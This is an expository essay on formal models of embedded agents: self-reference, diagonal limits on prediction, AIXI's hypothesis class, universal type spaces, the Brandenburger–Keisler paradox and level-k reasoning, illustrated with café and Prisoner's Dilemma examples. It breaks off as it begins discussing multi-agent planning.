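# Formal reasoning about a world that contains oneself and other agents like oneself

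## The modelling task and the background it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose, and game theory extends this to several agents choosing at once. Both usually start from a model that separates an agent, which picks actions, from an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. This division works well when the environment is a river or a deck of cards, but badly when it contains the agent itself or other agents who are reasoning about it by the same methods. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls agents that stand outside their environment "dualistic" and agents that are part of it "embedded". The task is to build a formal model for embedded agents. Game theorists, logicians and computability theorists have each supplied pieces of one.

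### The standard framework

The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and perhaps a reward, and the cycle repeats. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) divides the agent's side into a world-model (which states of the world produce which observations, and how actions change the state), a belief (a probability distribution over the current state) and a policy (a rule for choosing the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far). A utility function scores each complete course of events, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest expected score.

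Why an expected score, of all things? The classical answer is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, never prefers in a circle, does not reverse its preferences abruptly when probabilities shift slightly, and does not change its mind when someone mixes the same third lottery into both options in the same proportion. Then some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a single choice the formula is

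EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S),

where A is an action and the sum runs over the possible states S. The phrase "S if A" is deliberately loose, and a good deal turns on how one tightens it.

An agent seldom knows which environment it is in. The framework therefore gives it a hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds or opponents to which it assigns positive prior probability. The agent predicts with a Bayesian mixture, which is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose an agent considers two kinds of opponent, one that always cooperates and one that tosses a fair coin on each move to decide whether to cooperate, and gives each a prior of 1/2. After three cooperative moves, the first kind is 8 times as likely as the second, so it has probability 8/9, and the mixture gives a fourth cooperative move a probability of 17/18.

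A mixture always gives the data at least the probability that any one of its hypotheses h gave them, multiplied by h's prior weight. Its total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log(1/prior of h), even if every hypothesis is false. *Embedded World-Models*, a companion text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what can go wrong beyond prediction itself when the true world is missing from the class of hypotheses: the probabilities may oscillate forever, they may be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages or hidden causes may be arbitrarily poor. Most of the stronger theorems assume that the class contains the true world.

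### Why the agent has to stand outside

Nora and Pavel work in the same office and eat lunch at one of two cafés, North and South. Nora would like to sit with Pavel, but he would like to eat alone. Pavel chooses a café by guessing where Nora will go, and she knows this. She therefore can't just go where he has gone most often, as she could if he chose out of habit. Suppose she concludes that he will be at North, and goes there. Pavel, who knows the same facts and is just as clever, foresees this by retracing her reasoning and goes to South, so her conclusion was false. If she had concluded that he would be at South, he would have gone to North, so any definite prediction she makes about Pavel turns out false if she acts on it.

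The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a version in which a fugitive must choose among three bridges while an armed pursuer waits on the far bank. If he thinks she least expects him at a particular bridge, she will for that reason most expect him there. The entry contrasts acting on a passive world, as in kicking a rock downhill, with acting on agents who try to anticipate the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the same distinction to separate decision theory, which treats outcomes as "moves of nature", from game theory, where outcomes depend on how other agents reason.

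The standard framework fails in more than one place. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in any adequate decision table to be independent of the acts. Pavel's whereabouts meet this requirement in one sense, since Nora's walk to the café does not cause him to go anywhere. But they depend on the reasoning that produces her walk, and the table cannot represent that reasoning.

Size is also a problem, because Nora's model of Pavel must include his model of her, which includes her model of him, and a complete model would have to contain itself. Choosing an action is harder too. A dualistic agent treats the world as a function from actions to rewards and picks the action with the best reward. But *Embedded Agency* points out that an embedded agent's own action is one more fact about the world. The agent will take only one action, so it is unclear what "the reward" of any other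 action refers to.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, shows the difficulty most clearly. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable. If two AIXI agents interact, each is therefore generally missing from the other's hypotheses.

### Programs, source code and proofs

Most formal work on the problem replaces people with programs, because "reasons in the same way as I do" can then be defined exactly. A program is a finite list of instructions, and its source code is the text of that list. Source code is distinct from behaviour, since two programs can differ in layout or language and still give the same output on every input. Because source code is text, one program can take another's source code as input.

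A program can also obtain its own. This is less obvious than it sounds, since a program that simply contained a copy of its text would have to be longer than itself. Stephen Kleene showed how to get round the obstacle in 1938, and Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, gives the proof in one line. Write run(e, x) for the output of program e on input x. Let S(e, y) be the source code one gets by taking program e and fixing its first input at y, so that run(S(e, y), x) = run(e, y, x). Producing that code is a routine piece of text editing. Now take any computable function f(code, x), which one may read as "what I would like to do with input x, given my own code". Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a program z with

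run(z, x) = f(z, x).

To find z, let e be the program that computes f(S(t, t), x) on inputs t and x, and set z = S(e, e). Then run(z, x) = run(e, e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x), as required. If f returns its first argument, z is a quine, a program that prints itself. If f compares its first argument with an opponent's source code, z is a player that recognises exact copies of itself.

Having a program's source code may not be enough to predict what it will do. A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps, and no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether it will halt. The proof is a diagonal argument, which constructs an object that does the opposite of whatever is predicted of it. If such a decider existed, one could write a program that obtains its own code, runs the decider on it, and then halts if the decider predicts that it won't and loops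 forever otherwise. Halting also matters in games because if two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither run finishes and neither program ever acts.

An agent can also predict what a program will do by searching for a proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and a proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. A program can check whether a list is a valid proof and can search through all proofs in order of length. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express sentences such as "program p outputs Cooperate when given program q". If p does halt with that output, PA proves the sentence, because the steps of the computation can be written out as a proof. If p runs for ever, PA may or may not prove that it does.

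Missing the difference between "PA ⊢ φ" and "□φ" causes a lot of confusion later. "PA ⊢ φ" is our claim, made from outside PA, that PA has a proof of φ. "□φ" is a sentence about numbers, in the language of PA, that encodes this claim. Löb's theorem, which underlies cooperation by proof, concerns what follows when PA itself proves that □φ implies φ.

### Two test games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. The row player's payoff comes first.

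| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Matching pennies is the lunch problem played with coins. Each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response whatever the other player does, because it earns 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, each of which is a best response to the rest. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

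Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which the players pick definite sides, for the same reason that Nora failed. It does have an equilibrium if they may randomise. When the row player shows heads with probability p, the column player expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. These are equal only at p = 1/2. At any other value the column player has a single best reply, which the row player could then exploit. The same argument applies with the roles exchanged, so in equilibrium each player shows heads half the time and expects 0.

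This removes the contradiction but leaves other problems. At the equilibrium both sides of the coin have the same expected payoff, so a player who wants to do well has no reason to choose the probability 1/2 over any other. Theorists also disagree about whether the probabilities mean that players really randomise or describe their opponents' uncertainty about them, a dispute covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. How the players arrive at the equilibrium also needs explaining. MIRI objects that the theory assumes the players already know what the world looks like, when the goal was to model players who find out.

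### Two ways to value an action

There are two main ways to make the phrase "S if A" precise. Evidential evaluation uses the conditional probability P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A), which is how likely S is on learning that one has done A. Causal evaluation counts only what the action brings about. One version, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972, uses the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would be the case".

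The two give different answers when the players resemble each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike, know it, and have no contact. Suppose each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice she does. In the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so she cooperates. With these payoffs, she cooperates whenever the chance of a match is above 3/4. In the causal calculation, her choice does not affect the other's move. If q is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 2q + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every q.

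Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential evaluation favours taking only the closed box, while causal evaluation favours taking both. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some add that it may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the money is in place, but irrational to act on that disposition afterwards.

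Predictors and twins are ordinary for programs, since two copies of the same source code are twins by construction. Both definitions also have problems with embedded agents. If an agent is certain it will not do A, it gives A probability zero, so P(S | A) is undefined because its denominator is zero. Causal evaluation does not need that division, but it must define "if this program were to output A" when the program's code already determines that it outputs something else.

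### Five tests

A formal model of an agent among others like it can fail in several independent ways, and fixing one fault often makes another worse. Five tests distinguish these faults.

1. The model is free of contradiction. There must be at least one assignment of beliefs and actions to all the agents under which every rule of the model holds. Nora and Pavel, each required to predict the other with certainty and then to act on the prediction, have none.
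2. The agent and its peers lie inside its hypothesis class, so that it gives positive probability to what they actually do. AIXI fails this when it meets another AIXI.
3. The model fixes how the agent values actions, including those it will not take. "Maximise expected utility" is not enough, as the twins show.
4. A machine could compute the model's answers, or at least approximate them. Demski and Garrabrant defend idealisations that nobody could run, on the ground that they can still explain things one can run. The defence is weaker where the idealised agent succeeds only because it is bigger than its world. Between the computable and the hopeless lie limit-computable objects, which a computable sequence of guesses eventually approaches, with no known bound on how long that takes.
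5. The model yields definite and sensible behaviour in the test games. A model that permits every outcome passes the test of consistency and is useless. In matching pennies, sensible play means being unpredictable to an equally good opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it means, at the least, not cooperating with a player who is certain to defect. Whether twins should cooperate is exactly what causal and evidential evaluation disagree about, so in that case the test asks only for a definite answer that follows from the model's own way of valuing actions.

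## Testing whether the model contradicts itself

For a small model, one can check by hand whether the players' rules can all hold at once by writing each rule as a condition on the players' choices and trying every combination. In matching pennies, suppose the row player chooses side r, the column player chooses side c, and each predicts the other correctly and plays a best response. The row player's rule is then r = c and the column player's is c ≠ r, and none of the four combinations satisfies both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each player does whatever the other does, the rules are consistent but don't determine the outcome, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them.

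When the agents are programs there are infinitely many combinations, and one needs general arguments instead.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose a predictor P takes the source code of any program p and any input x, always halts, and prints C or D. Suppose also that whenever p outputs C or D on x, P(p, x) equals that output. The construction that ruled out a halting decider also shows that no such P can exist.

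1. Write a program d that begins by obtaining its own source code, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. Have d run P on its own code and its current input x.
3. Have d output D if P printed C, and C if P printed D.

P always halts, so d also halts, and it outputs the opposite of what P predicted. Excusing P from predicting programs that run forever doesn't help, because d halts. Adding a special clause about d doesn't help either, because the amended predictor P′ gets d right but fails on d′, the program built from P′ in the same way that d was built from P.

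The argument requires that d can run P to the end. Suppose P only has to predict programs that halt within a million steps, and can take a hundred million steps itself. P can then run any such program p and report the result. The program d is no longer a counterexample, because running P takes it well past a million steps. A predictor can therefore be right about any program that takes sufficiently fewer steps than it does. But two agents can't both predict each other this way, because each would need a hundred times as many steps as the other.

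### Programs that run each other

If the predictor P doesn't always have to halt, it can run program p on input x for as long as p takes and print whatever p prints, so it is never wrong. But when program d runs P to predict d's own output, P runs d, which runs P again, and so on forever, so neither program prints anything.

Two ordinary players can get stuck in the same way. If programs A and B each run the other to find out its move before choosing their own, neither halts. If A halted after a steps, its run of B must have finished sooner, so B would halt after b < a steps. But B also runs A to the end, so a < b, which is impossible. The players get stuck even if both are willing to cooperate. This regress is a different fault from a contradiction, because two players that copy each other's moves have two consistent outcomes but never reach either.

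A payoff table has no entry for a player who never moves, so the modeller has to add a default move, which may decide the outcome. For example, two friends who want only to eat together may each choose where to go by running the other's program. Neither would ever finish, but if the rule sends anyone still computing at noon to North, they meet there.

### Fitting the world into one of its parts

The size argument works without a contrary opponent. A world of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, while a part of it with m < n bits has only 2ᵐ, so the part can't hold a different record for each state of the whole. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an essay about agents that treat their own computations as processes in the world, gives a toy example. An agent called Cai believes it is the centre tile of a three-by-three grid in which every tile is white, grey or black. The grid has 3⁹ = 19,683 states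 and the tile has only 3, so Cai's reasoning can't be happening in that tile. Either it happens outside the grid or the world is far more complex than Cai thinks. A footnote adds that no agent can hold a complete model of itself, for the same reason that Nora couldn't.

One reader called this false because a program can contain an exact description of itself by quining. Others replied that a quine supplies only the source code, and that explaining a particular act may also require the contents of memory. They are right about programs that receive outside input. But if a deterministic program receives no input, its code determines every state of its memory, and running it reveals those states.

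A short program, consisting of some laws and a simple starting state, can likewise describe an enormous world with the agent and its memory inside. Counting also shows that most large states have no such short description, so whether one exists depends on the world. If one exists, the agent can store it. MIRI concedes that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and initial conditions and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

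Suppose such an agent tries to learn what it will do at noon by running its description of the world up to noon, and means to finish beforehand. The run contains the agent carrying out the same run, which must also finish before the simulated noon. Each run therefore has to contain a complete copy of itself and something more. This is the simulation regress again, and the obstacle is running the description, not having one. The agent could also reason about the description without running it. A comment under the essay sketches an agent that holds a program for the whole world and a quined copy of itself, and looks for proofs about what would happen in the world if its own program gave certain outputs.

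### Predicting from inside the world

Philosophers met the problem while arguing about determinism. Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knows the present state of the universe and its laws, and so can calculate the whole future. Karl Popper objected in 1950 that a predictor inside the world can't predict itself. Takács recounts, in an article on the paradox of predictability, that Popper drew this conclusion from Kurt Gödel's work. Even the London Review of Books' review of Popper's later book *The Open Universe* describes as reasonable his argument that no calculator can predict its own future.

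In 1960, Donald MacKay put the point in terms of belief. In his example, a scientist uses a complete description of a woman's brain to predict what she will choose. If she believed the prediction, her brain would change and the description would be out of date. The scientist can revise the prediction to allow for this, but the revised prediction is correct only if she believes it. So no complete prediction exists that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject.

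Takács's conclusion that determinism contradicts itself is too strong if determinism means only that the laws and the earlier state of the world fix the later ones. In MIRI's example, road builders look at any map of their planned route and then build a different one. A cartographer can still map the route correctly if the builders don't see the map. Every event in the example may follow from earlier ones, even though no map that the builders see can be correct.

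In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a version that involves neither programs nor any particular physics. Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. A device has a setup X(u) and a yes-or-no conclusion Y(u), with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Both depend on the history u, because the device is part of the universe. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each value Γ can take, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "does Γ have this value?" in every history with that setup.

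Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion. To answer "is your conclusion no?" correctly, the device would need a setup under which Y = −Y, so no device infers itself. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose that two distinguishable devices infer each other. Then device 1 has a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂, and device 2 has one that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁, like the opposed winning conditions in matching pennies. Some history contains both setups, and in that history Y₁ = −Y₁, which is impossible, so two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other.

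Wolpert's result holds even without chaos or quantum mechanics, for devices more powerful than any computer, and when someone has loaded the right answer into the device beforehand. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that it holds in a universe with finitely many states. But the definition of inference requires guaranteed correct answers to every form of the question, so the theorem doesn't apply to a device that is right 99% of the time. The theorem also allows either device to infer the other, but not both at once. For example, Pavel may predict Nora perfectly if she eats at North out of habit.

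### Rational players as machines

Game theorists usually leave out how a player reaches a decision. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) complained that one could easily name ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with a serious case behind it, for games in which moves reveal information. The second part of the paper (Binmore, 1988) explored what it would take to model "rational players" as computing machines. The standard formal model of such a machine is the Turing machine, which can carry out any program.

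Suppose each player's machine receives the other's source code and outputs a move. A fully rational machine would play a best response to every machine it might meet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "always defect" is such a machine. In matching pennies, at least one of the players has no such machine. Suppose the default moves differ, say heads for the row player and tails for the column player, and let R be any program for the row player. The column player can submit a program that obtains its own code, runs R against it, and shows the opposite side. If R halts, the coins differ. If R doesn't halt, the column program doesn't either, and the defaults differ. Either way, R fails to match a coin it could have matched. If the default moves are the same, the argument works with the roles exchanged, and the row player submits a program that copies.

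*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) examines when rational play is possible between two players who use computable algorithms and know each other's. It is possible if the games are restricted to a natural subset of solvable games and the opponents are themselves rational, and the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm. A player must therefore know what kind of opponent to expect before choosing how to reason, which is much of what the theory was meant to explain.

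Players can sometimes avoid this if they have more computing power than the strategies they face. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame considered players who meet repeatedly. If the strategies are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory, every strategy has a best response that some automaton can carry out, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine can always find it. However, Nachbar and Zame found that Turing machines can't always find best responses to other Turing machines.

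### Why a Bayesian mixture leaves itself out

A Bayesian player can learn from its opponent's moves without needing the opponent's source code, but a version of the diagonal argument still applies. Take any program that reads a finite sequence of bits and prints, as a fraction, the probability that the next bit is 1. Now construct a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the program assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the program is. The program never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its logarithmic loss grows by at least one bit per step. A mixture that gave this sequence a positive prior weight w would lose at most log(1/w) in total. So no computable predictor is a mixture over all computable sequences.

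AIXI relies on a mixture of this kind, due to Ray Solomonoff, in which shorter programs get more weight. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) explains why this mixture's predictions are hard to compute. No program can list exactly the computable probability distributions, so Solomonoff induction uses a larger class. A program can approximate each member of this class from below, and a member's probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some programs never print another bit. The mixture itself belongs to this class. But its probability for the next bit given the past is a ratio of two quantities that one can approximate only from below, and a better estimate of the denominator lowers the ratio. In general, the predictions are therefore only limit-computable.

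An agent acts on its predictions, so a world that contains an AIXI is generally not in AIXI's hypothesis class. In the discussion under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, one contributor says that a Solomonoff inductor can't consider the possibility that Solomonoff inductors exist, much less that it is one. A computable imitation that weighs every program running for at most T steps has the same problem, because running them all takes more than T steps.

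AIXI's predictions still keep their guarantee relative to every computable predictor. The guarantees for its actions are less secure because, as MIRI points out, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is in the class. One of these proofs, for a variant that acts partly at random, covers any environment that behaves like a Turing machine with access to coin tosses, but another AIXI generally doesn't behave that way.

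### The ladder of oracles

If the trouble is that AIXI is uncomputable, an obvious remedy is to add uncomputable worlds to the hypothesis class. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. If A is an oracle that decides whether any ordinary program halts, and the hypotheses are programs that can consult A, then the class includes the old mixture's predictions and worlds that contain them.

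But the agent now has a new mixture over the new class, and a machine that can consult A can compute its predictions only in the limit, not exactly. Kusum describes the next step, which uses an oracle A′ that decides whether programs with access to A halt. A machine with A′ can compute the predictions, but if programs with access to A′ are then admitted as hypotheses, it cannot compute the best predictor for the enlarged class. The diagonal construction works at every level, since a program built to contradict the predictor can consult any oracle the predictor consults. An agent can understand everything at the levels below it, but two agents at the same level are still missing from each other's hypotheses. The argument assumes that the oracle's answers are deterministic, so it doesn't apply to reflective oracles, which sometimes answer at random.

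### Assumptions one can give up

Each of these arguments relies on at least one of four assumptions, and one can build a consistent model by dropping one of them.

- **Deterministic answers.** The program d works by reversing a definite prediction. If P may answer at random, it can print C half the time. Since d does the opposite, it also outputs C half the time, and P's answers have the right probabilities.
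- **Complete prediction.** P had to answer for every program. A predictor that may stay silent can be right whenever it does answer, for instance by printing only what it has proved. Its owner then needs a policy for the silent cases.
- **Certainty about logical facts.** A classical Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs, so an agent with Pavel's source code would know what he will do. One can instead let the agent be unsure what a program that it has read will output. The price is high, because, as MIRI notes, no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything that a sufficiently rich theory implies.
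- **A complete model.** Each hypothesis had to give a probability to everything that might happen. Nora could settle for "Pavel goes where he doesn't expect me", which is true and names no café. Kusum's example is a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule at all. The ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail to learn even this, so an agent that is to profit from partial knowledge needs a way to represent it.

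## Writing down beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Game theorists usually write the beliefs of players like Nora and Pavel into the description of the game, rather than asking the players to work through their guesses about each other's guesses one by one. They then ask which actions are best responses to those beliefs.

The method comes from Harsanyi's (1967) *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. His example is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it expects the second firm to expect the first firm's costs to be, and so on without end. With n players, each has n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order expectations.

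Harsanyi replaced the sequence of beliefs about beliefs with a single label, the player's type. A type specifies everything the player knows that the others may not, including her payoffs and her beliefs about the other players' types. The game begins with a lottery that gives each player a type. Each player sees only her own type, but all of them know the lottery's probabilities. Ordinary game theory can handle such a lottery, so one can look for the game's Nash equilibria.

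### A game with two types each

In the lunch problem, the payoffs are common knowledge, so the types differ only in their beliefs. Suppose Nora is either N₁ or N₂ and Pavel is either P₁ or P₂. Both know the whole table below, but neither knows which type the other is.

| Type | Beliefs about the other player | Action |
|---|---|---|
| N₁ | 0.9 on P₁, 0.1 on P₂ | North |
| N₂ | 0.3 on P₁, 0.7 on P₂ | South |
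| P₁ | 0.2 on N₁, 0.8 on N₂ | North |
| P₂ | 0.6 on N₁, 0.4 on N₂ | South |

One can read off N₁'s beliefs to any order.

1. First order: she gives probability 0.9 to Pavel going North.
2. Second order: she gives 0.9 to "Pavel goes North, and thinks I will go North with probability 0.2", and 0.1 to "Pavel goes South, and thinks I will go North with probability 0.6".
3. Third order: with probability 0.9, she thinks, Pavel gives 0.2 to her being 90% sure that he will go North and 0.8 to her being only 30% sure. With probability 0.1, he gives 0.6 and 0.4 to the same two possibilities.

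In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Siniscalchi (2007) derives successive orders of belief from a similar table and explains why second-order beliefs have to be about Pavel's action and his belief together. If Nora had separate beliefs about the two, she couldn't tell whether Pavel expects her at South when he goes North, so she couldn't judge whether he is acting rationally.

Every type in the table plays a best response. N₁ goes North because Pavel is probably there, and P₁ goes North because Nora is probably at South. The lunch problem now has a consistent solution, which it lacked when each player had to predict the other with certainty.

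But with the payoffs of matching pennies, N₁ expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, N₂ expects 0.4, P₁ expects 0.6 and P₂ expects 0.2. All four expect a positive payoff, even though one player's gain is the other's loss. No single lottery could produce these beliefs, because Nora's and Pavel's average payoffs under it would both have to be positive and yet add up to zero. Harsanyi excludes such tables for most of his paper by assuming that everyone's beliefs come from the same lottery, although he later extends the theory to cases where they don't. If every belief in the table were 0.5, a single lottery could produce them. Every type would then expect 0, and each player's type would serve as a private coin toss.

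### A space that contains every type

The table leaves out most of the beliefs that Nora might have, for example that North and South are equally likely. To try to build a set of types that leaves none out, we first discard sequences of beliefs that contradict themselves. If Nora's first-order belief assigns probability 0.9 to Pavel going North, her second-order belief must also assign 0.9 to it in total. A sequence that meets this condition at every order is called coherent.

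Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993), proved two things about coherent sequences. First, each one corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the facts and the other player's whole sequence of beliefs. A coherent Nora may still suspect that Pavel is incoherent, so they then required each player to be certain that the other is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Second, the sequences that remain form a set T with

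T ≅ Δ(S × T),

where S is the set of facts that a player may be unsure of, including the other's action, and Δ stands for the set of probability distributions. In words, a type is a probability distribution over the facts and the other player's type, and every such distribution is a type. This T is the universal type space.

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, had already proved a theorem of this kind for any number of players. They also showed that finite models can approximate any model in the universal space as closely as one likes, which partly justifies using small tables like the one above.

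Both proofs need assumptions about S. Mertens and Zamir assume that it is compact, which for a set of numbers means closed and bounded. Brandenburger and Dekel assume that it is a Polish space, a class that includes every finite set and the real line. Their proof has to combine beliefs of every finite order into one distribution, and the theorem it uses to do so requires this assumption (Oyama 2015, lecture slides on *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*). Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, showed that a universal type space exists without such assumptions, but in that more general setting some coherent sequences correspond to no type.

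The universal type space shows that the regress of beliefs is consistent, which was the first of the five tests. It doesn't explain where a player's beliefs come from, and Harsanyi assumes that everyone knows the lottery. Most types also have beliefs that no program can compute, because even with only two cafés there are uncountably many types and only countably many programs. A finite table avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the table, and it records the players' conclusions without their reasoning.

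The beliefs also need not match what the players do. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), give an example in matching pennies where Ann is sure that Bob will choose one side, but Bob, who is right about her, chooses the other. Both players have valid types. The universal type space contains every type, but a player in it can still assign probability zero to the type she is facing, and so fail the second test.

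### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

The main result of Brandenburger and Keisler's paper concerns a simpler kind of belief that doesn't use probabilities. Each state of a player comes with a set of the other player's states that she considers possible. She *believes* a statement if it is true in all of those states. She *assumes* it if those are exactly the states in which it is true, so an assumption is the strongest statement she believes. If the states Bob considers possible are exactly those in which Ann goes North, he assumes that she goes North. He also believes that she goes either North or South, but he doesn't assume it.

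Consider the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong? If she does, the assumption she attributes to Bob is true, so she ought to think it right. If she doesn't, that assumption is false, so she ought to think it wrong.

The word "wrong" is slightly imprecise here, and the formal proof avoids it. Let D be the set of Ann's states x such that, in every Bob state Ann considers possible in x, Bob rules out x. Suppose that Ann, in state x, believes that Bob assumes D.

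1. If x is in D, take any Bob state y that Ann considers possible (there is always at least one). Bob in y assumes D, so he considers every state in D possible, including x. But x is in D only if he doesn't.
2. If x is not in D, then Ann considers possible some y in which Bob considers x possible. Bob in y assumes D, so he considers only states in D possible. Then x is in D after all.

This is a two-person version of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Abramsky and Zvesper study it as an interactive form of the diagonal argument in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010).

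It follows that no model of this kind is complete for its own first-order language, the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" applied to the model's relations. A model is complete for a language if each player can assume any statement in that language about the other player that is true in at least one state. Brandenburger and Keisler show that every model fails this condition for one of a few simple statements, such as "Bob considers everything possible" or "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

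The theorem doesn't apply if players only need to be able to *believe* every possible statement. A model is then easy to build, in which each type considers exactly one state possible and every state is the one that some type considers possible. There are also models in which Ann can assume anything about Bob, provided that he can't do the same about her. Making the players less self-aware doesn't remove the paradox. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares it with G. E. Moore's sentence "p is true but I don't believe p". Moore's sentence is impossible to believe only for someone whose beliefs are consistent and who also believes that she has them, whereas consistency alone makes the Brandenburger–Keisler belief impossible for Ann.

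Topological models avoid the paradox by limiting what players can assume. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models in which, for each nonempty compact set of the other player's states, a player has a type that assumes that set. These models are complete for a language that has "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but lacks "not". The players can express "Ann considers it possible that Bob considers her actual state possible", but not its denial, D. The universal type spaces also exist because of restrictions on which beliefs count, so the paradox doesn't refute them.

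The drawback is that the theorist can say things about the players that the players can't assume about each other. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether any language avoids the paradox in every game and still lets us express rationality and belief in rationality, and derive the standard solutions of games from them.

### Stopping after a few steps

A more practical approach, used in level-k models, is to cut the sequence short. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others, and a level-k player assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1. Suppose each member of a large group guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50, so level-1 players guess 33.3, level-2 players 22.2, and level-k players 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0.

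In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004), a level-k player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level j is proportional to τʲ/j!, where τ is the average level. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, and a level-4 player 22.8. Further reasoning changes the guess very little, because even players at the highest levels expect many others to guess at random.

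These models have some merit as descriptions of people, since the results of experiments with guessing games fit players who reason only a few steps. The models are also consistent, because each level refers only to lower ones, and easy to compute. *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) extends Harsanyi's type spaces to cover players who reason to a finite depth.

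But they fail badly when all players reason at the same level. If everyone is at level 2, each player expects an average of 33.3, but the actual average is 22.2. Whatever level the players share, the average they expect is 1.5 times the actual one. The cognitive hierarchy model has the same fault, because a level-k player assigns zero probability to another player being at level k or above.

In the lunch problem, more depth doesn't even reduce the error. Suppose level-0 players always go to North. Level-1 Nora goes to North to join Pavel, and level-1 Pavel goes to South to avoid her. Level-2 Nora therefore goes to South, and so does level-2 Pavel, who expects her at North. He is wrong about where she will be, and each wrongly believes the other reasons at level 1. At level 3 Nora goes to the wrong café, at level 4 Pavel does, and they keep alternating at higher levels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma,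 such mistaken beliefs don't affect the players' choices, because defecting is the best response to any belief about the other player.

### Planning with models of other agents

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) builds nested beliefs into a method for choosing actions over time. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard framework for an agent that can't see the state of the world directly.

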